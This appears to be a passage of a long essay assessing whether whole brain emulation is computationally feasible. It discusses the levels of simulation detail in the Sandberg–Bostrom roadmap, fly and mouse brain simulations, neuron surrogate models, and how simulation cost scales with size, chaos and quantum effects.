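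Whether learned or physics-based models rank higher can still depend on the measure. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based models usually win when the score counts only extremes that occurred, but learned models usually win when it penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted wind speed near the ground substantially better than its learned one at every forecast length. The evidence no longer supports a general claim that learned models fail when weather exceeds past records. But the 2022 records were set in the same atmosphere that produced the training data, only a few years later, so they test fairly modest departures from that data.

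Learned models also depend on the physics-based models they outperform. Their main training data come from reanalysis, in which a physics-based model combines scattered observations into a complete picture of the past atmosphere. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* says operational learned systems still rely on conventional methods to prepare their starting data. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* reduces this dependence by also using live satellite data and training on measurements from weather stations. The Met Office is testing that model, but its *Exploring future forecasting* describes physics-based forecasting as the foundation and AI as a complement.

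### What carries over to brains

Greater accuracy may also require steeply more computing in brain simulations, since they too use finer divisions and may be chaotic. The weather figures do not apply to brains, because they reflect the atmosphere and the instruments that observe it. If the aim is intelligence, error growth should matter less, because the simulation only has to behave as the original plausibly could. This makes it more like a climate model, which has to get typical weather right but not the weather on a given day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that learned climate models can closely reproduce key statistics of the detailed simulations they were trained on.

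They also cite simplified learned models that lacked some of the system's variables and responded wrongly when outside conditions changed. This failure would be serious in a brain model, which has to respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations and learn from them. AlphaFold can leave out the path by which a protein folds because its users want the final shape, but a brain model can skip only the steps that thinking does not depend on, and neuroscientists do not yet know which those are.

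The biggest difference is that brain researchers lack comparable data. Weather researchers have decades of records of the whole atmosphere, and protein researchers have a large public archive of measured structures. No such record exists of the activity of all the neurons in a human brain, let alone the state of its synapses. The same physics applies everywhere in the atmosphere, so a weather model can learn about storms in one region from similar storms in another. A brain model might likewise learn about one neuron from others of the same type, but each brain is wired differently, and its wiring would have to be measured separately.

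Researchers could instead generate training data by running a detailed simulation, but they lack the computing power to run one of a whole brain. Bostrom's worry that a shortcut found this way would come too late for the first machine therefore applies here too. Simulating a single neuron takes much less computing, so surrogates for neurons largely avoid this problem, but researchers would still need to check whether a brain built from them behaves correctly as a whole. Forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather every day, and CASP compares predicted protein structures with measured ones. Brain researchers have no comparable score for a simulation of a whole human brain, so they cannot yet plot its accuracy against computing power as Thompson and colleagues did for weather.

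## Which level of detail a brain simulation needs

A brain simulation can stop at the level where further detail no longer affects how the brain behaves on a larger scale. The sceptic's third premise is that this level is deep. If it is shallow, the huge computing requirements of the deeper levels don't matter.

### Scale separation

A simulation can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without following each small part if the system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. This means that its large-scale and small-scale processes differ so much in size, energy or speed that they become uncoupled. In a laser, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a simulation can accurately model how the beam's modes grow and decay without including the atoms. In a digital computer, logical operations are separate from the underlying electric currents, so an emulator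 can ignore the voltages.

Turbulent fluids have no such separation, because eddies of every size exchange energy with larger and smaller ones. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that predicting the large-scale flow therefore requires simulating the entire small scale. This seems too strong, because weather models give useful forecasts with grid cells several kilometres wide. They use formulas for the average effect of the eddies they leave out.

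Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have a separation. A simulation might be able to replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple model of how the synapse changes signals, or replace individual molecules with concentrations. They think it less likely that a simulation could replace single neurons with minicolumns, which are narrow columns of cortical neurons. They consider a separation at the scale of atoms likely, but simulating the brain at that scale would be computationally demanding.

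They argue that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no separation at any scale. A model at any level would leave out smaller parts that still affected the outcome, so it could not reproduce the brain's internal causes. But they expect a separation at the atomic scale at the latest, so the more realistic danger is that the separation lies at a scale too small for anyone to afford to simulate.

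The cost argument would fail if the separation were at levels 4 to 6. If AI chips keep improving at the rate Epoch AI measured, a million dollars would buy enough peak speed for level 4 in about 2032, level 5 in about 2055 and level 6 in about 2072. It would not buy enough for level 10 until about 2176, if physical limits allowed it at all.

The level of detail needed also depends on what the simulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that reproduces a particular person, including their memories and skills. A machine intelligence only has to meet the first standard, so it might need less detail, or at least less accurate data about any one brain.

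### The case for a shallow level

One argument for simulating the brain at a shallow level of detail is that the brain tolerates noise. Synapses are unreliable, heat moves every molecule randomly, and recordings of the electric field in brain tissue contain tens of microvolts of background noise. Thought can hardly depend on random differences much smaller than these.

Sandberg and Bostrom use thermal noise to limit the precision a simulation needs. They suggest ignoring energy differences smaller than the energy of thermal noise, about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, unless the differences occur in isolated subsystems or too quickly for heat to even them out. Rounding errors are easy to keep below the noise because each extra bit halves them. A signal stored in M bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 log10(2^M) decibels, or about 6 decibels per bit.

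Some of the brain's randomness comes from small numbers of molecules. For example, a few chance encounters between molecules can determine whether a gene switches on. A program can imitate this randomness by drawing random numbers with the right statistics, without tracking each molecule.

However, noise hides only those details whose effects are random. Suppose a chemical makes every synapse 1% more likely to pass on a signal. Nobody could see the difference at a single synapse, but 10^15 synapses would all shift in the same direction, and the brain might behave quite differently. Noise is therefore a good reason to think a simulation can ignore the paths of single molecules (level 10), but a much weaker reason to think it can ignore the concentrations of chemicals and proteins (levels 6 and 7).

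Expert opinion in 2007 also favoured fairly shallow levels. Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the participants at their Oxford workshop, and the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about shallower models. Two others thought some elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although mature emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The poll is weak evidence because the group was small and probably unrepresentative. The roadmap's acknowledgements list only 13 participants, including an economist and several philosophers, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably more optimistic about it than most neuroscientists.

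### The case for a deeper level

Very small causes can change what an animal does. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. This is a problem for models at levels 2 and 3, which average over many neurons, but less of a problem for level 4, which represents each neuron. To extend the argument to molecules, a sceptic would have to show that molecules influence a neuron's firing in some way that random numbers or a simple rule cannot imitate.

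Fiala, who proposed the original hierarchy of levels, thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain. But he expected that a simulation would probably need level 6 or deeper to include everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells, changes in proteins and random synaptic transmission contribute to the brain's computing. The roadmap gives informal estimates for many such complications:

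| Feature of the brain | Needed for an emulation? | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | 1 to 3 variables per synapse |
| Undiscovered transmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Perhaps 50 substances, handled like the known ones |
| Undiscovered ion channels | Very likely | More types of channel, handled like the known ones |
| Chemicals that spread between cells | Somewhat likely | A model of diffusion and of the space between cells |
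| New neurons and rewired connections | Somewhat likely | Models of how cells grow |
| Processing by glia, the brain's supporting cells | Possible | At least ten times the memory, but with slower updates |
| Electric fields acting on nearby neurons | Possible | About 1.4 × 10^12 compartments and 10 terabytes |

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond instead of carrying a signal from one to the next. More than 200 were known in 2008. Because they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably have to include them all.

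But a model doesn't always have to simulate chemistry to include a chemical's effects. According to simulations the roadmap cites, dopamine from a single synapse is detectable up to 20 micrometres away, and half of it is gone after about 100 milliseconds. A level 4 model could represent this as a temporary change in how easily nearby neurons fire, without computing the concentration in every compartment. The sceptic therefore has to show that deep mechanisms matter in ways no such summary can capture.

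Long-term learning seems the process most likely to require a more detailed simulation. Synapses and neurons' branches can change over hours, days or months, which involves gene expression and many interacting proteins. A simple rule might predict a synapse's response over the next second but not how its history will affect it next week. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest leaving out the growth of new neurons if an emulation only has to run faithfully for a few days. An intelligent machine would presumably have to keep learning for longer than that.

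### Computing in microtubules

Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthetist, argues that the brain computes at a much smaller scale than individual neurons. He attributes consciousness to microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that support a cell and serve as tracks for transport inside it. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, in his 1987 book he considers emulating a mind with quantum devices modelled on the microtubule network.

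The roadmap also cites a 2006 calculation by Tuszynski, which assumes that microtubules perform non-quantum computation. It gives the brain 10^28 FLOP/s and 10^19 bytes of memory. With 10^11 neurons, each neuron would perform 10^17 FLOP/s, which was Bostrom's upper estimate for the whole brain in 1998. The total of 10^28 FLOP/s lies between the roadmap's requirements for levels 8 and 9. It is a million times the requirement for level 5, which adds about 35 years to the wait at Epoch AI's rate.

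If microtubules are quantum computers, the computation needed to simulate them on ordinary hardware could instead grow exponentially with their number. Sandberg and Bostrom put that number at 10^16, but the figures they list give about 4 × 10^11. Those figures are 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, an average length of 768.9 micrometres, and neurons filling a thirtieth of the brain.

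The main objection to the quantum version is that quantum states in warm tissue break down too quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that they last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds, which the roadmap describes as about ten orders of magnitude shorter than the time scales of neural activity. Hameroff and others replied that some mechanism might make these states last longer. But Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry, and no brain function that seemed to require them.

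The non-quantum version doesn't depend on fragile quantum states, but it has other problems. Sandberg and Bostrom ask why animals would evolve large brains, which use a lot of energy, if each cell could do so much computing. Other cells also have microtubules, so microtubules alone cannot explain a brain's intelligence.

The brain's power use also makes 10^28 microtubule operations per second hard to believe. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature Landauer's limit lets it erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Fewer than one operation in a million could therefore erase a bit. Microtubules would have to compute almost reversibly in a warm cell, and nobody has shown that they do.

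### A fly brain made of simple neurons

A simulation of the fruit fly's brain provides some of the best evidence for a shallow level. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons using a wiring diagram traced from electron microscope images. The model is at level 4 and treats every neuron as the same simple unit. Incoming signals raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires if its voltage reaches −45. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The team adjusted only one constant, the size of the voltage change that a single synapse causes, and took the others from earlier research.

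They then activated taste neurons in the model and checked whether the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis for feeding. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100. This suggests the model's success depends on the actual wiring rather than general properties of networks.

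Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. In 106 of the tests, they used light to activate one type of neuron at a time in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of them produced it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92, or 87%. On the other 58 tests, the model's accuracy was 84%.

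Several of the successful predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. Another prediction concerned two groups of touch-sensitive neurons that connect to a cell that triggers grooming. One group has 103 synapses onto this cell and the other has 78, so one might expect both to activate it. In the model only the first group activated the cell strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same difference.

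The model's errors suggest what is missing. It wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not trigger feeding. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so there was nothing to inhibit. A modeller can fix that within level 4 by giving neurons some background activity. The model also failed for a cell type called Usnea, which seems to use neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that often act as neuromodulators. Fixing that error may require simulating more chemistry, or at least including a summary of its effects.

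Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model to predict exact firing rates, and most of their tests check only whether a neuron or muscle responds. The behaviours are also quick reactions that involve no learning. Level 4 therefore appears to be enough to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, but a fly can do far more than that. Even a much smaller nervous system can depend on more than its wiring. Shiu and colleagues cite research on the worm *C. elegans* in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread, partly because of signals outside the synapses.

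### The largest simulations

Simulations of mammal brains are much larger, but their builders have done far less to check that they behave correctly. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku. It has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), 86 connected brain regions. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments, which puts the simulation at level 5. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the simulator's developers, describes the neurons as "perisomatic". In the Allen Institute's models of this type, only the area around the cell body has active ion channels, and the branches conduct signals passively. The mouse-cortex simulation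 therefore leaves out some of the detail that level 5 can include.

The simulation took up to 32 seconds for each second of brain activity. If it ran at the 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s that Feng and colleagues list for it, it used about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron for each simulated second. At that rate, simulating 10^11 neurons in real time would take 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is within the range of estimates for level 5.

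Other detailed simulations have run much more slowly. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of part of the rat's cortex that takes about six days on clusters with 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, more than 800 times slower than real time.

The mouse simulation was mainly a test of computing. The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state, not performing a task. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model has no plasticity (lasting changes in its connections), no neuromodulators and no detailed sensory input. He estimated that Fugaku could also hold a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but warned that running a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

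The human-sized simulation by Feng and colleagues is only at level 4. They used integrate-and-fire neurons and left out plasticity because too little is known about how it works across the whole brain. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small region and the strength of the connections between regions, but the program drew the individual connections at random. They report computing times of nearly 50 minutes but not how much brain activity these covered, so the simulation's speed relative to real time is unknown.

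To show the model's behaviour, they plotted the firing of 5,638 neurons from four small regions under normal and epileptic conditions. The normal pattern looks steadier. They did not compare either pattern with recordings from a person, and they acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not yet match brain scans well. The table compares these simulations with the fly model.

| Simulation | Level | Neurons | Time per second of brain activity | What its builders checked |
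|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, Shiu and colleagues | 4 | 127,400 | Not reported | 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% correct |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 5 | 9 million | 32 seconds | Technical feasibility, in a resting state |
| Human-sized brain, Feng and colleagues | 4 | 86 billion | Not reported | Firing patterns, without comparison to recordings |

The fly model has less than 1/600,000 as many neurons as the human-sized one, but it is much better evidence of the level of detail a simulation needs. Without a wiring diagram and behaviour to compare with, nobody can tell whether a larger simulation fails because its neurons are too simple or because its connections are wrong.

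### Replacing detailed neurons with surrogates

Researchers can also look for a separation inside a single neuron by training a surrogate model to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of the neuron. If the surrogate succeeds for every input the neuron would receive in a working brain, then using it in place of the detailed simulation would not affect the rest of the brain, and the details inside the neuron would not need simulating.

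Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tried this with a detailed model of a large pyramidal neuron from the cortex. Their surrogate, a neural network, received the signals arriving at the neuron's synapses and predicted, to the millisecond, when the neuron would fire. It needed five to eight layers to predict accurately, but only one hidden layer when they removed one type of receptor, NMDA, from the detailed model. NMDA receptors respond more strongly to a signal if the membrane around them is already active, so nearby signals on a branch can reinforce one another.

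Both sides can use this result. A sceptic can point out that the simple neurons of level 4 have no branches, so they miss processing that a neural network needs several layers to imitate. But the network imitated it without tracking ion channels or the voltage in each compartment, which suggests that a simulation may need to include what a neuron's branches compute but not how they compute it.

Later surrogates keep some of the biology. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) replaces the branches of a hippocampal neuron with a small neural network that supplies the current the branches would send to the cell body. A single compartment with this network closely matched the voltage of the fully detailed model and ran up to ten times faster.

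*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a much larger speed-up for three types of human inhibitory neuron. The team started from 37 cells that other researchers had recorded in human brain tissue. No single model reproduced a cell's full range of behaviour, so they used about 60 detailed models per cell, which an evolutionary search had fitted to the recordings. They then trained one surrogate for each type of neuron. Each surrogate predicts the voltage at the cell body from an injected current and a few measurable features of the cell, such as its resting voltage.

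The detailed simulator needed about 36,200 seconds for 10,000 predictions. The surrogate was 1,940 times faster when it made one prediction at a time and 3,640 times faster when it made five at once. These speedups don't show how many fewer operations the surrogate used, because the simulator handled one prediction at a time and the surrogate probably gained a lot from running on a GPU. The table shows the surrogates' errors relative to the detailed models, and the detailed models' errors relative to recordings.

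| Type of neuron | Voltage, surrogate vs detailed model | Voltage, detailed model vs recordings | Spike count, surrogate vs detailed model | Spike count, detailed model vs recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVALB | 1.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 42.5% |
| SST | 1.9% | 15.4% | 12.0% | 34.8% |
| VIP | 2.7% | 24.5% | 18.0% | 49.5% |

By these measures, replacing the detailed model adds less error than the detailed model already has. The surrogates did worse on one measure: they failed to fire when the neuron should have fired in about 2% to 3% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the detailed models. Ghafourpour and colleagues caution that they had only one or two recordings per cell for comparison.

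A more detailed model can be less accurate than a well-fitted simpler one, because each added mechanism brings constants that somebody has to measure or guess. The models with the larger errors in the table include a neuron's shape and its ion channels, and fitting them can take hundreds of thousands of processor hours, yet they still miscount spikes by 35% to 50%.

The tests were also fairly easy. The currents were steady and differed from the training examples only in strength, and the main results are for models that were included in the surrogates' training. In a brain, a neuron receives thousands of changing signals spread over its branches. The surrogates also predict one neuron at a time. In a network, each error in a spike becomes an error in another neuron's input, and these errors might average out or build up. A surrogate trained on a neuron with fixed properties would also not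 reproduce later changes caused by learning.

### A test that could settle the question

The most direct test is to simulate the same circuit at several levels of detail and compare each version with recordings from the living animal. Ideally, the data on the circuit's wiring, its neurons' chemistry and its activity should all come from one animal, so that a mismatch reflects the level of detail rather than differences between animals. Researchers would fit each version to some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

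Repeated recordings of the same circuit under the same conditions differ, and no model can be expected to have an error smaller than that difference. If the level 4 version's error is already about that small, level 4 is enough for that circuit and that behaviour. If the level 4 error is much larger than the difference between recordings but the level 5 error is not, the circuit needs something that level 5 includes. The difference between recordings can be large. For the PVALB neurons, Ghafourpour and colleagues found a 20% disagreement between repeated trials on their measure of missed firing, compared with the surrogate's 1.9%.

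Deeper models have more constants to adjust, so they can fit the recordings for the wrong reasons. To make the results easier to trust, researchers should also test how each version responds to changes it was not fitted to, such as silencing a neuron or adding a drug. They should also try to repair a shallow model before giving up on it. If a level 4 fly model fails for Usnea, for example, they could add one slow variable for the effect of its neuropeptides before simulating the chemistry.

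Computing power would not be a serious obstacle to simulating a fly's brain, which has about 50 million synapses. If each synapse has one compartment, as in the roadmap's estimate for humans, level 5 would need about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, level 6 about 5 × 10^17 and level 7 about 5 × 10^18. The fastest supercomputers could run simulations at all three levels in real time or only a few times slower.

The data are much harder to get. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends finding out which details matter by collecting full sets of wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and flies. Very few datasets combine even wiring and activity from one animal. No method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Recording a brain's normal activity is often not enough to determine a model's constants,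 so researchers also have to stimulate and silence particular neurons.

These obstacles may not last long for small animals. In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of zebrafish and fly brains could be three to eight years away, and a human emulation probably a few decades away. Even if level 4 is enough for a fly, it might not be enough for a person. Human pyramidal neurons have large branches full of NMDA receptors, and Beniaguev and his co-authors needed several more layers in their artificial neural network to imitate a neuron with these receptors.

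## Whether the cost of simulating a brain explodes with its size

A level of detail that works for a fly might still be unaffordable for a person if the computing needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In an online debate about brain emulation, one participant argued that this is very unlikely. If current physics is right, the time needed to simulate a brain is probably the number of neurons multiplied by the time needed to simulate one neuron in enough detail. Nature, this participant added, never deals with complexities like the factorial of the number of neurons. (The factorial of n is the product of all the whole numbers up to n. For 10^11 neurons it has about a trillion digits.)

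Another participant gave two reasons to doubt this. The cost of simulating planets is not proportional to their number, and the participant saw no reason why it should be for neurons. Moving a brain onto a conventional computer, which keeps its memory apart from its processor, could also add complications that don't exist in nature. This participant expected the wait to last centuries or even millennia, assuming computing kept growing according to Moore's law.

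That forecast of success within millennia implies that simulating a brain takes a very large amount of computing power, but not an amount that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold growth every 5.8 years, a thousand years would multiply computing power by about 10^172. If each added neuron doubled the computing power required, all that growth would add only about 570 neurons to the largest possible simulation.

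### Neurons and planets

Most parts of a brain directly affect only a few others. A neuron sends signals through its own synapses, and a patch of membrane exchanges current with the patches beside it. If a brain has n neurons with k synapses each, and a program spends c operations on each synapse at each of s time steps, the total cost is

n × k × c × s operations

The cost is proportional to the number of neurons, n, as long as the number of connections per neuron, k, stays the same. If every neuron were connected to every other, k would be n − 1 and the cost would grow roughly as n^2. A brain of 10^11 neurons would then have 10^22 connections, ten million times the roadmap's figure of 10^15.

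Planets are like neurons in the fully connected brain, because each one pulls on all the others. A system of n bodies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the Sun and its eight planets make 36 pairs, and twice as many bodies would make 153. The sceptic is right that the cost isn't proportional to the number of planets. But it grows as n^2, which is polynomial, so the example gives no reason to expect an exponential cost for neurons.

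Programs can also avoid calculating every pair. From far away, a cluster of stars pulls almost as if all its mass were at its centre. A standard method sorts the bodies into groups, and groups of groups, and treats each distant group as a single body. The number of calculations per body then grows only as log n, so the total grows as n log n. For 10^11 bodies, there are 5 × 10^21 pairs, but this method needs only about 4 × 10^12 calculations (using base-2 logarithms), multiplied by a constant that depends on the accuracy required. Doubling the number of bodies then multiplies the number of calculations by about 2.05 instead of 4.

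Dmytry points out that neurons affect one another through electric fields, electrical synapses and astrocytes (a type of glial cell) as well as through chemical synapses. Electrical synapses and astrocytes mostly act on their neighbours, so they add connections without making every cell interact with every other. An electric field reaches much further, but a program can calculate it on a grid, and the computation needed is nearly proportional to the number of grid cells. Dmytry's own estimate uses a grid, so it only doubles when the brain's volume doubles.

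Even if the cost grew as n^2, the wait to simulate a larger brain would only double. At Epoch AI's rate, going from simulating a mouse brain to simulating one with a thousand times as many neurons would take about 35 years instead of 17.

### What a conventional computer adds

The neurons in a brain all work at once, whereas a single processor has to update them in turn. That takes n times as long for n neurons, but the formula above already includes this factor. The processor also has to find each synapse in memory. Even a program that read through its whole memory for each of the 10^15 synapses would perform about 10^15 × 10^15 = 10^30 reads per time step. That would be impractical, but the number of reads would still grow only as the square of the number of synapses.

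Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect that the time needed to simulate a brain won't grow exponentially with the brain's size. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that details such as how a machine arranges its memory can change the exact time a problem takes, but almost none of these details affect whether that time is polynomial or exponential. Quantum computers may be an exception. He also notes that a polynomial-time program remains polynomial-time if it calls another polynomial-time program. So if simulating one neuron takes polynomial time, a program that updates every neuron in this way does too.

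A polynomial number of steps can still be enormous. Aaronson points out that 1.00000001^n steps would take far less time in practice than n^10000, although only the first is exponential. For n = 10^11, these are about 10^434 and 10^110,000 steps, both impossibly many. But the computing requirements discussed here grow only as n or n^2, and the measured slowdown from conventional hardware is much smaller than these examples might suggest. Feng and colleagues' human-sized simulation ran at about 1% of its machine's peak speed, so moving data around slowed it by roughly a factor of a hundred.

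The weak point in the original formula is the time needed to simulate one neuron "in enough detail". If that detail includes an exact forecast of chaotic motion or the joint quantum state of many particles, simulating even one neuron might take exponential time.

### Chaos and the number of digits

AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* uses a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks to show how errors grow in a chaotic system. Suppose two balls approach a disk of radius R along parallel paths a small distance d apart. They hit the disk at slightly different angles, so they leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R radians. After travelling a distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, each bounce makes the gap at least five times as wide. A gap the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, reaches 2.4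 centimetres after 12 bounces, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

To predict N bounces, the starting position therefore has to be about 5^N times as precise as the final answer. This is an exponential requirement, but a computer stores a number as a string of digits, and each extra digit makes it ten times as precise. The number of extra digits is log10(5^N), or about 0.7 × N. Twelve bounces need about 8 extra digits, a hundred need 70, and a thousand need 699. In general, if errors grow as e^(λt), a prediction over time t needs

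λt / ln(10) ≈ 0.43 × λt extra digits

The amount of computation grows faster than the number of digits, but not exponentially. Multiplying two d-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about d^2 steps. A program that predicts N bounces does a few such multiplications for each bounce, with numbers of about 0.7N digits. One multiplication per bounce would take about N × (0.7N)^2 steps in total, or about 0.5 × N^3. For a thousand bounces, that is about 5 × 10^8 steps, and an ordinary computer can do a few times that many in seconds.

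AI Impacts nevertheless concludes that nobody, however intelligent, could predict more than 12 bounces of a real ball. Under quantum mechanics, measuring the ball's position much more precisely than the width of an atom makes its velocity less certain. A faster computer would not help, because the limit is on how precisely anyone can measure the starting state.

Extra digits remove only rounding errors, but a program that moves forward in time steps also makes a small error at each step. If it reduces these errors only by taking shorter steps, the number of steps has to grow exponentially with the length of the prediction. For smooth equations, programmers can avoid this by using more accurate formulas for each step as the prediction gets longer, so that the computation grows only polynomially. A more accurate simulation of the atmosphere also needs a finer grid, whereas a brain model with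 a fixed set of neurons and synapses does not.

Brain activity can quickly become unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews measurements of how long an error in the starting state takes to double, which is equivalent to losing one bit of information about that state. Errors doubled in 5 to 10 milliseconds in a group of coupled neurons from a guinea pig, and in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in human brain activity during an epileptic seizure. Researchers still disagree about whether normal activity recorded from the scalp is chaotic or just noisy.

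A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant bits. If rounding errors grew at the guinea pig neurons' rate, they would make an exact prediction worthless within about a quarter to half a second. Tracking the neurons for a minute would take 6,000 to 12,000 bits per number. Multiplying such numbers by long multiplication takes roughly 9,000 to 35,000 times as much work as multiplying 64-bit ones. This increase is similar in size to the roadmap's increase from spiking neurons to electrophysiology.

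An emulation doesn't need this precision if its errors only have to stay below the brain's own noise, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest. Even a brain restarted from exactly the same state would diverge from its first run, because heat would jostle its molecules differently and chaos would amplify the differences. A program's small errors have much the same effect if they don't all push the brain in the same direction, so the number of digits can stay the same however long the simulation runs.

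One objection is that chaos might be useful to the brain. According to AI Impacts, neurons in a rabbit's olfactory bulb normally fire chaotically, but when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, they settle into a regular pattern specific to that smell. The bulb may store its memories this way. A simulation would have to reproduce the change from chaos to the right pattern, but not the exact chaotic firing beforehand, which is different each time. An ability that a brain can rely on has to work despite the brain's own noise. If chaos contributes only variety to such an ability, a program can get the same variety from random numbers.

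### Why quantum states are different

A classical model of n particles needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity, so a thousand particles need 6,000 numbers. A quantum model can need vastly more, even if each particle has only two possible states, "up" and "down".

Two such particles have four possible combinations: up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. Their quantum state assigns each combination a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of finding the particles in that combination. With n particles there are 2^n combinations. If the particles are entangled, meaning that their joint state can't be captured by describing each one separately, the model generally needs all 2^n amplitudes. Aaronson's example is a thousand particles, which need 2^1000 amplitudes, or about 10^301, while the visible universe has only about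 10^80 atoms.

The table shows how much memory the full state takes if each amplitude occupies 16 bytes.

| Two-state particles | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 17 gigabytes |
| 45 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 560 terabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 18,000 terabytes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^31 bytes |

Lux's 1,100 terabytes of GPU memory could hold the state of 45 particles. Doubling the memory would allow one more particle. A single ion channel has thousands of atoms, so the exact method becomes impractical at scales far smaller than a whole neuron.

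A program can simulate a thousand coin tosses by drawing a thousand random numbers, even though the tosses have 2^1000 possible results, so having many possible outcomes isn't enough to cause this problem. Amplitudes are harder to simulate because they can be negative or complex, which means two routes to the same outcome can cancel each other. A program that samples one route at a time misses the cancellation. It can try to recover the effect by averaging over many samples, but the number needed often grows exponentially with the number of particles.

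### Approximations and quantum computers

Chemists still simulate molecules with thousands of atoms, because they rarely need the exact quantum state. The most widely used quantum method, density functional theory, calculates how densely electrons fill each region of space instead of tracking the joint state of all of them. The computing it requires usually grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as much. Molecular dynamics requires even less, because it treats atoms as classical particles and uses formulas for the forces between them. Its computing requirements grow close to proportionally with the number of atoms.

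Another method works well for a chain of particles in which distant parts are only weakly entangled. It stores two D-by-D tables of numbers for each particle and calculates an amplitude by multiplying the appropriate tables. A chain of n particles needs 2 × n × D^2 numbers. With n = 1,000 and D = 100, that is 20 million instead of 10^301.

Each of these approximations has a weakness. Density functional theory relies on an approximate formula for how electrons influence one another and can give wrong answers when many electrons are strongly correlated, as in some enzymes that contain metals. The usual force formulas in molecular dynamics cannot describe chemical bonds breaking and forming. In the chain method, D has to grow exponentially with the entanglement between the two halves of the chain, and it can reach 2^500 for a thousand particles.

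Nobody knows an approximation that works in polynomial time for every quantum system, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers into primes in polynomial time. An ordinary computer that could efficiently simulate any quantum system could simulate a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, and so could factor large numbers efficiently too. According to Aaronson, the best known method for ordinary computers takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for an n-digit number, and most of the encryption used on the internet depends on factoring being hard. Someone may still find a faster method, so this is not a proof that no such approximation exists.

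A quantum computer would avoid the explosion because its own parts obey quantum mechanics. Aaronson credits this idea to Richard Feynman and others in the early 1980s. A machine with n quantum bits can represent n two-state particles without writing down 2^n amplitudes. It simulates the particles' motion through a series of operations, each on a few quantum bits. If each particle interacts with only a few others, the number of operations grows polynomially with the number of particles and the length of the simulation. Measuring the quantum bits at the end gives one outcome rather than the full list of amplitudes, which is enough for a brain simulation because a real brain also produces only one outcome at a time.

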